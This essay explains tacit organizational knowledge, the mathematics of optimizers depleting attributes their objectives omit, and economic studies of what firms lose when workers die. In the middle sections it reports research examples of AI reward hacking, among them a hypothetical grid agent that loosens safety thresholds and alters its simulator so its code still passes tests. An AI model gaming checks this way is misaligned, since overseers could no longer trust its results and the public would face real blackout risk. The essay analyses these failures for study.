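# Tacit organizational knowledge, staff cuts and the objectives given to business AI

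## What tacit organizational knowledge is and where it is held

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not stated, and sometimes cannot state. Every organization depends on some of it. For example, an experienced mechanic can hear that a bearing is about to fail, and office staff know whom to ask about a difficult customer without consulting a list. Such knowledge is usually missing from manuals and from the figures managers use to judge the work.

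Particular people hold much of an organization's tacit knowledge, so a firm that cuts staff to improve its measured results may lose knowledge whose value it never measured. The same problem arises when an AI system with a numerical goal decides on the cuts. The size of the loss depends on what kind of knowledge the departing people had and on who or what else in the organization holds it. The loss may be very small, since some knowledge is out of date and some remains with colleagues or in procedures and equipment.

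### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a design for AI agents that pass knowledge between colleagues, gives examples from office work, including the reasons behind an old design decision and the memory of what failed last time. Polanyi rarely used the phrase "tacit knowledge." Henry points out in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that Polanyi preferred "tacit knowing" because he wanted to explain how people solve problems and make discoveries. An organization about to lose an employee is concerned instead with which parts of that person's knowledge could pass to somebody else.

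The sociologist Harry Collins took up that second question in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), where he sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unstated.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if someone made the effort. Sometimes they keep it secret, but more often the expert does not realize that the other person lacks it. Henry, who writes about clinical medicine, gives the example of a doctor seeing a patient about a rash. He is running late and thinking about his next appointment, so he fails to notice that she is annoyed, which she could have made explicit with one remark.

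*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do and its owner cannot describe. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A cyclist who can balance still needs a sense of how other road users behave before she can ride through traffic. In Henry's medical example, a patient found her new doctor kinder than the last one. Her judgment rested on a shared sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor, for which nobody has a formula.

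Most real skills mix all three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal still depends on collective knowledge.

The kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how far they can be codified, that is, turned into text, data, rules or a trained model. Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. For somatic knowledge, the result may be an equation or a measuring device, which is of limited help to a learner. He regards collective knowledge as beyond explication "as far as we can foresee," but allows that a future science of social life could change that. Henry reads him as having shown that nobody can ever make it wholly explicit. Collins's weaker claim is safer to rely on, because it is a forecast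 about technique that new techniques can overturn. Sundaresan expects AI memory to approach only relational knowledge.

Collins adds that relational knowledge, until someone states it, looks and feels like other kinds of tacit knowledge, and anyone who needs it has to go to the person who has it. A firm that dismisses the only person who knows an unwritten fact therefore loses that fact, even if the person could easily have written it down.

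### The laser that nobody built from the literature

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory announced in early 1970. The work was small in scale. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had made a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later interviewed researchers at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The case suited him because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

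Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped involved people moving for a longer stay. Intermediaries were no use unless they had built the device themselves. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never made a laser, and both failed. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working model, could not get it to run, and gave up.

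Part of the explanation was the length of one wire. Collins told *Physics Today* in a *Q&A* (2021) that a builder with only a circuit diagram naturally set the large, heavy capacitor down on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to fire. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be. Builders who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, so they got the short wire whether or not they knew why it mattered.

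The experts did not always know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this part alone.

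It is debatable how much of this knowledge was tacit in any deep sense. The university laboratories were competing, and some members admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves you have done the thing but never enables anyone else to do it. Collins's accounts also vary. In 2021 he described the information in the journals as very good, but in 1974 he had reported that some respondents found the early articles more misleading than helpful. He has since classed much of the laser builders' knowledge as relational. Pinch (2013) has questioned whether some of Collins's examples support the conclusions he draws from them.

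A more modest claim survives these objections, namely that competent specialists with documents, money and a strong motive still needed contact with someone who had done the job. Even when a later article supplied scale drawings and part numbers, the American laboratory using it began by telephoning the authors. In a similar but slower case, physicists at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating, and Western groups failed to reproduce the result for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes that failure only partly to missing tacit knowledge. Handover notes from a departing employee's last week are unlikely to convey such knowledge better than the published laser papers did.

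### Organizational memory and its carriers

An organization keeps what it has learned in other places as well as in its people. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson gave the usual definition of organizational memory in 1991: stored information from an organization's history that it can use in present decisions. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) lists the five "retention bins" in which they located it: individuals' recollections; culture, meaning how members think and feel about problems; the logic by which the organization turns inputs into outputs; its structure; and its physical workplace. *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover* (Galan, 2023), a review of the empirical research, also identifies repositories outside the organization. In one study it covers, outside groups and interested members of the public were able to retrieve policy lessons that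 government had forgotten.

The scheme is theoretical. Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative study, according to Fiedler and Welpe, and some scholars regard organizational memory as only a metaphor. Fieldwork gives a better idea of what it looks like from day to day. For *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone helpline at a Silicon Valley company, whose agents answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel rules. In the opening exchanges of one call, an agent they call Joan used three software systems, the telephone system, a scrap of paper and her own short-term memory. Her mental work up to that point was largely knowing which of these to use. The agents also relied heavily on one another for information. Ackerman and Halverson conclude that such a group has many small memories, which its members have to combine as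 they work. They also note that Walsh and Ungson's list leaves out internal archives, such as databases and paper files, an omission they assume was an oversight.

To study staff cuts, it helps to group these carriers by what happens to them when somebody leaves. People take their recollections, skills and judgment with them. Knowledge that a pair or a team holds jointly can suffer when one member leaves, even if everyone else stays. Routines, the procedures that people repeat, usually outlast any one member if enough of the remaining people can carry them out and recognize the cases that do not fit. Records remain, but someone has to find and understand them, and the laser builders show how much a reader may already need to know. Tools can carry knowledge that no employee could explain, as the frame around the capacitor did for anyone who copied it without asking why it was there.

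### Transactive memory

A team's joint knowledge includes its transactive memory, the shared knowledge of who knows what. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* defines it as a division of cognitive labor in which members of a group split up the work of learning, storing, retrieving and passing on information from different fields. The psychologist Daniel Wegner first analyzed it, mainly in couples. For example, the partner who agrees to pay the bills comes to know about the household's money, and the other partner only needs to remember whom to ask.

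Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested the idea in the laboratory. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and some individually. A week later, all the participants worked in same-gender groups of three to recall the procedure and then build a radio. Those who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained individually joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

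Everyone in the experiment had learned to assemble a radio, so a lack of instruction cannot explain the gap. But people who have trained together also know and perhaps like each other better, which might help by itself. So the researchers examined videotapes of the groups for social factors and for signs of transactive memory: whether members specialized in remembering different parts of the assembly, worked together smoothly, and trusted one another's knowledge of radios. Transactive memory accounted for most of the benefit of group training. This finding rests on observed associations, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two kinds of training. Three people building a radio also differ greatly from a company department, but Lewis and Herndon (2011) report in a review of later research that both field and laboratory studies have consistently linked transactive memory to better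 group performance.

An organization can therefore lose working knowledge by breaking up a group, even if it keeps every member. A written directory of experts is only a partial substitute. Sundaresan observes that people stop updating such directories as their workload grows.

### Optimizers, objectives and a repair depot

An *optimizer* is any decision-maker, human or machine, that keeps changing things to raise a stated score. The *principal* is the person or organization on whose behalf the optimizer acts. Principals care about many things but can measure only some of them, so they give the optimizer a *proxy objective*, a measurable score that stands in for everything they value. An *unmentioned attribute* is anything the principal values that the score leaves out, and a mathematical theorem gives conditions under which optimizers deplete such attributes. A manager whose bonus depends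 on unit costs is an optimizer, and so is a *business agent*, an AI system that makes business decisions over many steps to pursue a goal its principal has set. Either can choose *downsizing*, a deliberate reduction of staff, as distinct from people leaving by choice.

Suppose a company runs a depot where 20 technicians repair equipment that customers send in. Head office judges the depot on cost per repair and turnaround time. One technician is a veteran whom the others consult about rare faults. She listens to the symptoms, suggests where to look, and goes back to her own bench.

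The depot's dashboard shows the two headline figures and the numbers behind them: wages, spending on parts, the dates each item arrives and leaves, and how many repairs each technician completes. When a colleague solves a rare fault on the veteran's advice, the repair counts toward the colleague's total. The time the veteran spent helping lowers her own total, so she looks like a somewhat slow technician on the dashboard.

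| What the dashboard omits | Who or what holds it | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask about a rare fault | The team, as transactive memory | Yes, but the list would need upkeep |
| Which faults the standard test procedure misses | The veteran (relational) | Yes, if someone thought to ask her |
| How a part sounds or feels shortly before it fails | The veteran (somatic) | In principle, perhaps as sensor readings |
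| When a repair is good enough for a given customer | The veteran and long-serving colleagues (collective) | Not fully, on Collins's account |
| Why the test bench has an extra bracket | The bench itself, and whoever fitted the bracket | Yes, while that person is still there |

These omissions matter only to the extent that the company can use the knowledge. The veteran's low total understates her contribution if customers still use the old models on which the rare faults occur. If they have replaced those models, her advice may be worth little and the total may be a fair measure. Head office could not tell from the dashboard whether the old models were still in use.

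## Why an optimizer gives up what its objective leaves out

The repair depot's two headline figures, cost per repair and turnaround time, do not measure what the veteran technician knows. Her job is at risk because keeping that knowledge also takes wages and working hours, which an optimizer can spend on something else to raise its score. If keeping the knowledge took no resources, the optimizer might ignore it and it would survive.

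Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They had AI systems in mind, but the mathematics does not require the optimizer to be a machine.

### The model and its first theorem

The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute the principal cares about. More of any attribute is better, other things being equal. Every attribute uses limited resources, so only some combinations are feasible. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

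The proxy objective depends on only some of the attributes and increases whenever one of those increases. The optimizer changes the world step by step, staying within the resource limit, and in the long run raises the proxy objective as high as that limit allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how it does this.

By their Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

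The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimizer settled on a state in which some attribute the objective leaves out was still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little would free some resources without changing the score, which doesn't depend on it. The optimizer could then raise the score by using those resources on an attribute that does count. The original state was therefore not the best available, so the optimizer would not have settled there.

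This argument doesn't assume malice or ignorance. A manager who acts only on the score will make the same decisions as one who has never heard of the veteran, even if he knows her advice is valuable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the result "may not even be suboptimal." If the depot's customers have replaced all their old equipment, the company should let the knowledge of old faults go and spend the money elsewhere. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the proof assumes only that the proxy objective rises with the attributes it mentions, and nothing about what the other attributes are worth. An optimizer therefore gives up knowledge its objective leaves out whether or not that knowledge is valuable, so the loss doesn't by itself show that the principal is worse off.

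### The depot in numbers

A small calculation shows how the loss can happen. Let *a* be the depot's measured efficiency and *k* its tacit knowledge, each on an arbitrary scale starting at zero. The company values both equally, so the depot's value is *a* + *k*, but head office sees only *a*. The depot's budget and working hours limit *a*² + *k*² to at most 100. Because the terms are squared, each further unit of either one uses more of that 100 than the unit before. Raising efficiency from 6 to 7 uses 13, and raising it from 9 to 10 uses 19.

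The depot starts at *a* = 6 and *k* = 8, which uses the whole budget, so it can gain efficiency only by giving up knowledge. For example, it could move the veteran from advising colleagues to doing her own repairs, or replace her with someone cheaper.

| Measured efficiency (*a*) | Tacit knowledge (*k*) | Value (*a* + *k*) | Knowledge lost per further unit of efficiency, at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
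| 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.75 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |
| 9.5 | 3.12 | 12.62 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | no further gain possible |

The last column, *a*/*k*, is the rate at which the company gives up knowledge for efficiency with the budget fully used. At the start, it gives up three quarters of a unit of knowledge for each unit of efficiency, so it gains more than it loses. The gain and loss are equal when *a* and *k* are both about 7.07, and after that each step loses more than it gains. By the end, the score has risen by two thirds, while the value has fallen from 14 to 10.

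These numbers are invented. In this example the best possible gain is 1 percent and the eventual loss is more than a quarter, but another curve would give other proportions. Value can also fall from the first step, as it would for a depot that started at *a* = 8 and *k* = 6.

The example simplifies one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, in which a system recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put the first two in the objective because those are the easiest to measure. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops. In the paper's simulations, the overall result is eventually a loss whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

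### Why early success is no evidence of safety

At first, the depot's score and its value rise together. The value peaks at 7.07, but nothing on the dashboard changes there, and the score keeps climbing. A second depot, where efficiency gains are harmless all the way to the end, would have early results that look just the same, so head office cannot tell from the improvement which kind of depot it has.

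A sensible choice of objective should also produce early success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as, roughly, how much value changes for each unit of resources spent on it. At the depot's starting point, sensitivity is 1/12 for efficiency and 1/16 for knowledge, so efficiency is the right attribute to increase. They prove that if the objective contains the most sensitive attributes and the optimizer does not waste resources, small improvements in the score also improve true value. Good early results therefore confirm only that the objective suited the starting point. At the depot, knowledge becomes the more sensitive attribute once *a* passes 7.07.

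Sometimes an optimizer improves its score by using up something its objective doesn't mention. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid looks more reliable to anyone watching the outage count, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up.

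The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, he observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

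Even if a company's most efficient depots also have the most know-how, maximizing efficiency may not preserve that know-how. The two may go together because good managers look after both, but that correlation comes from depots that nobody has yet pushed hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. Neth suggests that Theorem 1 explains why such correlations disappear when the proxy is pushed hard, since the optimizer uses up the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

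Goodhart's law has exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that more optimization does not always reduce what the principal cares about. But it is hard to tell which case applies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Without a mathematical description of the gap between the objective and the intention, a harmless gap looks the same as one that leads to failure. The depot's turning point is easy to find only because the example gives a formula for *k*. A real head office has no such formula, and any loss of value may take a long time to appear in its accounts.

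### How large the loss can be

With a floor of zero, the depot's value cannot end below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers cases where the loss has no such limit, and it has two conditions.

One condition concerns the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least some chosen level of value, ignoring the floors for now. For every such level, this set must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or is worth less than the chosen level. Diminishing returns are roughly enough to ensure this, with each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adding less value as the attribute grows, until the gain shrinks to zero.

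The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually brings value to or below the chosen level, however low that level is. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, an optimizer can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without value falling that low.

Neth considers the compactness condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not show that any actual principal will lose. A principal loses only if the floor is low enough, and it may not be. For example, a badly run depot that starts at *a* = 4 and *k* = 5 has a value of 9. Full optimization raises that value to 10, so the company gains even though the depot has lost all its tacit knowledge.

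The condition is too strong because it excludes any case with a limit to how bad things can get. For example, shareholders in a limited company cannot lose more than they have invested, so Theorem 2 does not apply to their losses, even though an optimizer could still ruin the company.

Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Theorem 1 then implies that full optimization leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. The depot that starts at 6 and 8 meets the condition, because the best it can do without any tacit knowledge is 10, compared with 14 now.

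This is the more useful of the two tests for a question about staff cuts. In it, a company imagines that it has completely lost a certain body of knowledge and spent all the savings well. If it would be worse off than it is now, an optimizer that ignores the knowledge is dangerous when left to run to the end. The knowledge was not worth its cost if the company would be better off.

### Employees who are paid by results

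Economists reached a similar conclusion about people thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

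Suppose a technician divides her attention between her own repairs, which the company counts, and helping colleagues, which it does not. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each repair. How tired she gets depends only on the total attention she gives, not on how she divides it. If she moves an hour from helping to repairing, she earns more and is no more tired. The same is true of every other hour she spends helping, so however small the bonus is, she gains by moving all her attention to repairs.

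If the company pays only the fixed wage, moving an hour from one task to another changes neither her pay nor her tiredness, so she is willing to divide her time as the company asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they do not mind working. Under that assumption, if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the fixed wage is better for the employer than any bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk. Their example is a home renovation, in which the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy, care or helpful advice.

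This all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that an hour of one task is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for the general case. The best bonus rate is a fraction, and its numerator is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a further unit of attention to the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome attention to one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the burden of the unmeasured task grows as the worker does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much attention the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each further unit she gives to the measured one. The numerator is therefore the employer's gain from a little more measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work lost.

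When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller, and can even be negative. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger, because it encourages both. Which case applies at the depot is an empirical question. Advising colleagues takes time from the veteran's own repairs, but a junior technician may learn by doing more repairs.

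Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to the care of assets that are hard to value. They find that if the firm owns the asset and its care matters enough, the best contract for an employee is again a fixed wage, because a bonus for output would draw effort away from maintenance. They cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who benefit from the long-term value of their restaurants, pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest. Managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profits. This pattern fits the theory but does not rule out other explanations.

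A depot's know-how is an asset of this kind, since the company benefits from it but no accountant puts a figure on it. A manager judged on cost per repair therefore has a reason to replace the veteran. If the company pays the veteran by the repair, she also has a reason to stop giving advice, so the company may lose the benefit of her knowledge before anyone dismisses her.

An AI agent has limited computation, even though it does not get tired. Wang and Huang (2026) use this limit to extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, the quality of the agent's work has many dimensions, and its developers evaluate only some of them. The agent's behavior depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the principal values, to the extent that training has instilled it. Only the second influence applies to the dimensions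 that are not evaluated. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into these dimensions than would be best for the principal, whatever training method the developers used.

This conclusion is milder than Theorem 1. The neglected dimensions get too little effort, but they do not necessarily fall to their minimum, because the agent has absorbed some of the principal's values. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain access to more tools, since evaluators would also have to check how the tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190. They assume that a constant share of the pairs interact in ways that matter, and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs. A business agent with access to payroll, scheduling and purchasing systems is a plausible case, though Wang and Huang did not study one.

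### Where the argument weakens

All of these results depend on assumptions that a real company may not meet.

Some of the knowledge's value may already appear in the measured score, for example if the veteran's advice on rare faults noticeably shortens turnaround time. Suppose the depot's score is *a* + *c* × *k*, where *c* is the share of the knowledge's value that reaches the dashboard. Full optimization then stops where *a*/*k* equals 1/*c*. If half the value reaches the dashboard, the depot ends with *a* at about 8.94 and *k* at about 4.47, worth 13.42. If three quarters does, it ends with *a* at 8 and *k* at 6, worth 14, which is where it started. Above three quarters, full optimization leaves the company better off. Only value that reaches the dashboard before the optimizer makes its next decision counts toward *c*.

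The proof of Theorem 1 relies on lowering an unmentioned attribute to free resources, but keeping tacit knowledge may not use any. The extra bracket on the depot's test bench uses none, so an optimizer gains nothing by removing it. The bracket is still at risk, because in the worst case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, an optimizer destroys a large amount of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in the score. The bracket would last until someone found a small reason to replace the bench.

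A depot with waste in it can also improve for a while without losing knowledge. At *a* = 6 and *k* = 6, the depot uses only 72 of its 100 units of resources and is worth 12. Raising efficiency to 8 would increase its value to 14 and leave its knowledge unchanged. A staff cut that removes real waste has this effect. Theorem 1 describes only the end of the process and does not guarantee that an optimizer will remove the waste first.

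The optimization may stop early. The depot is no worse off than at the start as long as efficiency does not exceed 8. Managers often stop well short of the limit because they have met their target, moved to another job or run into employment law. Marklund and colleagues formalize this as Goldilocks' Law. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that fully optimizes a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what the principal wants. But even an objective with very little of this information can improve on the starting point if the agent's optimization is limited enough.

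Their proof shows only that a suitable objective and a suitable degree of restraint exist, not how a principal can find them. In its basic form, the catastrophe result also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only in a special case. Neth also points out that the principal has to notice that true value is falling to stop in time, which is difficult because the principal used a proxy for the very reason that true value is hard to measure. Even a principal who notices the fall may not know whether the optimizer caused it.

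Finally, the floor may be tolerable. If the depot's knowledge cannot drop below 6, full optimization ends at 8 and 6, and the company is back at 14. The company gains if the floor is higher and loses if it is lower. In a real depot, the floor depends on how much knowledge remains in colleagues, procedures and equipment after particular people leave. That figure has to come from evidence about what happens to organizations when people leave, not from a theorem.

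### When the objective mentions everything

An obvious response is to add tacit knowledge to the objective, perhaps as a rating that colleagues give one another. Theorem 1 would then no longer apply to tacit knowledge. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much protection this gives when the objective covers every attribute but gets the trade-offs between them wrong.

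Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant and whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both. Depending on how the objective weighs the two, it may still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction altogether. The general theorem concerns states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If any such state is bad for the principal, some objective that rewards every attribute will lead an optimizer to it.

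In the depot example, any weight on efficiency more than a third too high leaves the company worse off than at the start. If the objective includes both efficiency and knowledge but gives efficiency twice the weight, the optimizer ends at 8.94 for efficiency and 4.47 for knowledge, worth 13.42 in total. This is the same point it reached when half the value of the knowledge appeared on the dashboard. Including the knowledge still helps a good deal, since leaving it out would have reduced the total to 10. The theorem is also somewhat reassuring, because it shows that an optimizer of this kind at least wastes nothing.

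Cross and colleagues also prove results about objectives that are almost entirely correct. In one example, two trains approach a junction where an agent sets two switches. The operators assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting one, depending on which, and 0 to diverting both, which would make them crash. An objective that matches these values except for assigning 1.0 to the crash is wrong about only one state in four, but an agent that optimizes it will cause the crash. The theorem applies to any finite set of states, none of which the principal regards as perfect. If the objective is allowed to be wrong about even one state, it can lead to the worst outcome. There is more room for error if the principal regards some states as perfect.

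The result is even stronger in a world that varies continuously. Cross and colleagues let the objective differ noticeably from the principal's values only rarely, and they prove that a catastrophic objective exists however rare and small the permitted differences are. They construct one by making small adjustments to the true values and adding a very thin spike at the worst possible state, which gives that state the highest score. Random checks would almost never hit the spike, but a powerful enough optimizer would find it.

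These theorems prove that such objectives exist but don't show how often they occur. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the objective with the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural objectives that pass a strict similarity test to be well aligned with what people want. They also cite evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions, which might make isolated spikes unlikely. They could not turn this into a probability because how simple a function is depends on the computer used to define simplicity.

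That reassurance is reasonable for small, scattered errors, but not for the depot's original dashboard. Whenever a company scores its operations on the figures it already collects, it ends up with an objective that omits tacit knowledge, even if nobody designed it that way. An objective based on cost per repair and turnaround time is simple and natural, and it leaves out all of the veteran's advice.

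## What firms lose when one experienced person leaves

Economists have estimated what a firm loses when an employee leaves by following firms and coworkers after an employee's sudden death. They observe pay, patents or sales and infer what the dead person contributed.

When an experienced person leaves, the firm loses her skill, including what she had learned about that particular firm. Her closest colleagues lose knowledge that was useful only in working with her, such as a practiced way of dividing up a problem. People in other jobs may also become less productive because their work depended on hers, a relationship economists call *complementarity*. Even a recruit with similar skills will not have spent years working with the people who stayed.

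### Why researchers study deaths

It is hard to tell from resignations and layoffs what a firm loses when someone leaves, because the reasons for the departure may also affect performance. People leave when a firm is doing badly or when they get a better offer. Managers lay off the people they think they can spare, often when sales are already falling. If performance then drops, the departure may be a cause of the decline or a symptom of it. An unexpected death usually has nothing to do with the firm's prospects, so a decline that follows is easier to attribute to the loss of that person.

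A death also ends all contact. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Filling the Gap* that inventors often keep sharing knowledge after one of them changes employer, so it is unclear how much the people left behind lose when a colleague changes jobs.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022), the largest study of this kind, uses German social security records to examine about 34,000 deaths of full-time workers under 65 between 1980 and 2007. All worked in firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees, chosen because one death is a noticeable shock to a firm that small. To exclude deaths from slow illnesses, Jäger and Heining dropped the 42 percent of reported deaths in which the person had been in hospital or on long sick leave during the previous five years.

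For each death, Jäger and Heining found a similar worker at a similar firm where nobody died that year. The two workers had the same age, sex and level of education and were in the same tenth of the earnings distribution. Their firms had the same number of employees and similar average pay. Jäger and Heining matched them using data from four years before the death, so they could use the years in between to test whether the two groups of firms were already diverging. Pay in the two groups moved in parallel until the death and diverged only afterwards. Firms that had a death were also no more likely than the others to have another one later, which suggests that dangerous or stressful conditions did not explain the results.

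### What the German firms did next

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in a revision of *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, found that a worker's death raised the pay of the remaining staff. This would not happen if firms could immediately replace anyone with an equally good outsider. In the year after a death, coworkers earned €187 more than their counterparts in comparison firms, a rise of 0.66 percent, and were slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for all coworkers came to €4,241 per death, or about 13 percent of the dead worker's annual earnings.

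The firms also hired an average of 0.40 extra workers in the first year and another 0.31 over the next two, less than one for each worker lost. They had 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms in the first year, and from the third year the difference was too small to detect. The recruits were older and more experienced than the people these firms would normally have hired, so the firms seem to have looked for someone like the person they had lost.

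The pay rise suggests that the remaining workers had become more valuable to their employer, but it could have other causes. Grief or fear might make a workplace less attractive, so that the firm has to pay more to keep people. More workers should then have left, but fewer did. Promotions into the dead person's job explain some of the increase. Jäger and colleagues estimate that moves into better-paid occupations account for at most about a third of it, although their records could miss promotions within an occupation. Longer hours are harder to rule out. The researchers found no change in hours, but their detailed data cover only 2010 to 2015 and may not capture overtime well.

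The evidence that long experience matters is suggestive. Over the full five years, coworkers' pay rose detectably only after the death of someone with more than ten years at the firm. In the 2022 version, however, the estimates were too imprecise to show a difference between short and long service.

### What a replacement costs

*Replacement cost* is everything a firm spends or loses until it has restored a departed worker's contribution. Employers surveyed about recruitment, hiring and training typically report costs of about one month's pay. Jäger and Heining estimated replacement cost at about two years' pay.

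That figure comes from a model fitted to the changes in pay, hiring and retention, not from any firm's accounts. In the model, a firm that is one worker short can hire somebody or raise pay so that fewer of its current staff leave. To keep its costs down, the firm uses both methods until one more worker costs the same either way. What it pays to keep an extra worker therefore indicates what it would have to spend to hire one.

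The calculation can be done roughly without a model. After a death, each coworker received about €534 more over five years and stayed, on average, 0.022 years longer. That works out to about €24,300 for each additional year of work, or roughly a year's salary. The sum is large because the firm gives the raise to everyone, including the many who would have stayed anyway.

| Method | Replacement cost in annual salaries |
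|---|---|
| Employer surveys | about 0.08 (one month's pay) |
| Extra pay per additional year of work retained | about 1 |
| Jäger and Heining, fitted model | 2.3 to 3 |
| The same model, if coworkers may also have worked longer hours | 1.34 |
| Jäger and colleagues, revised model | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The revised model, if coworkers may also have worked longer hours | 0.65 |
| The revised model, if customers are more sensitive to price | 4.4 |

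The estimates vary this much because some of the model's assumptions cannot be determined from the data. One is how strongly a firm's sales respond to its prices. The last row of the table is based on a response consistent with other estimates for Germany, but the model then implies that new recruits earn minus €63,000 a year. Jäger and colleagues chose a weaker response partly because it gives a plausible starting wage. They now put the cost at between 65 and 278 percent of an annual salary, so "about two salaries" is best read as one point in that range.

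Even 65 percent is nearly eight months' pay, far more than employers report in surveys. Jäger and Heining think surveys leave out the raises that keep other staff from leaving and the time it takes to find out whether a recruit suits the job. They add, citing Polanyi, that surveys count formal training, while much of what a newcomer has to learn about a firm is tacit and comes only with time. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure tacit knowledge, and a slow search for candidates would also make replacement expensive.

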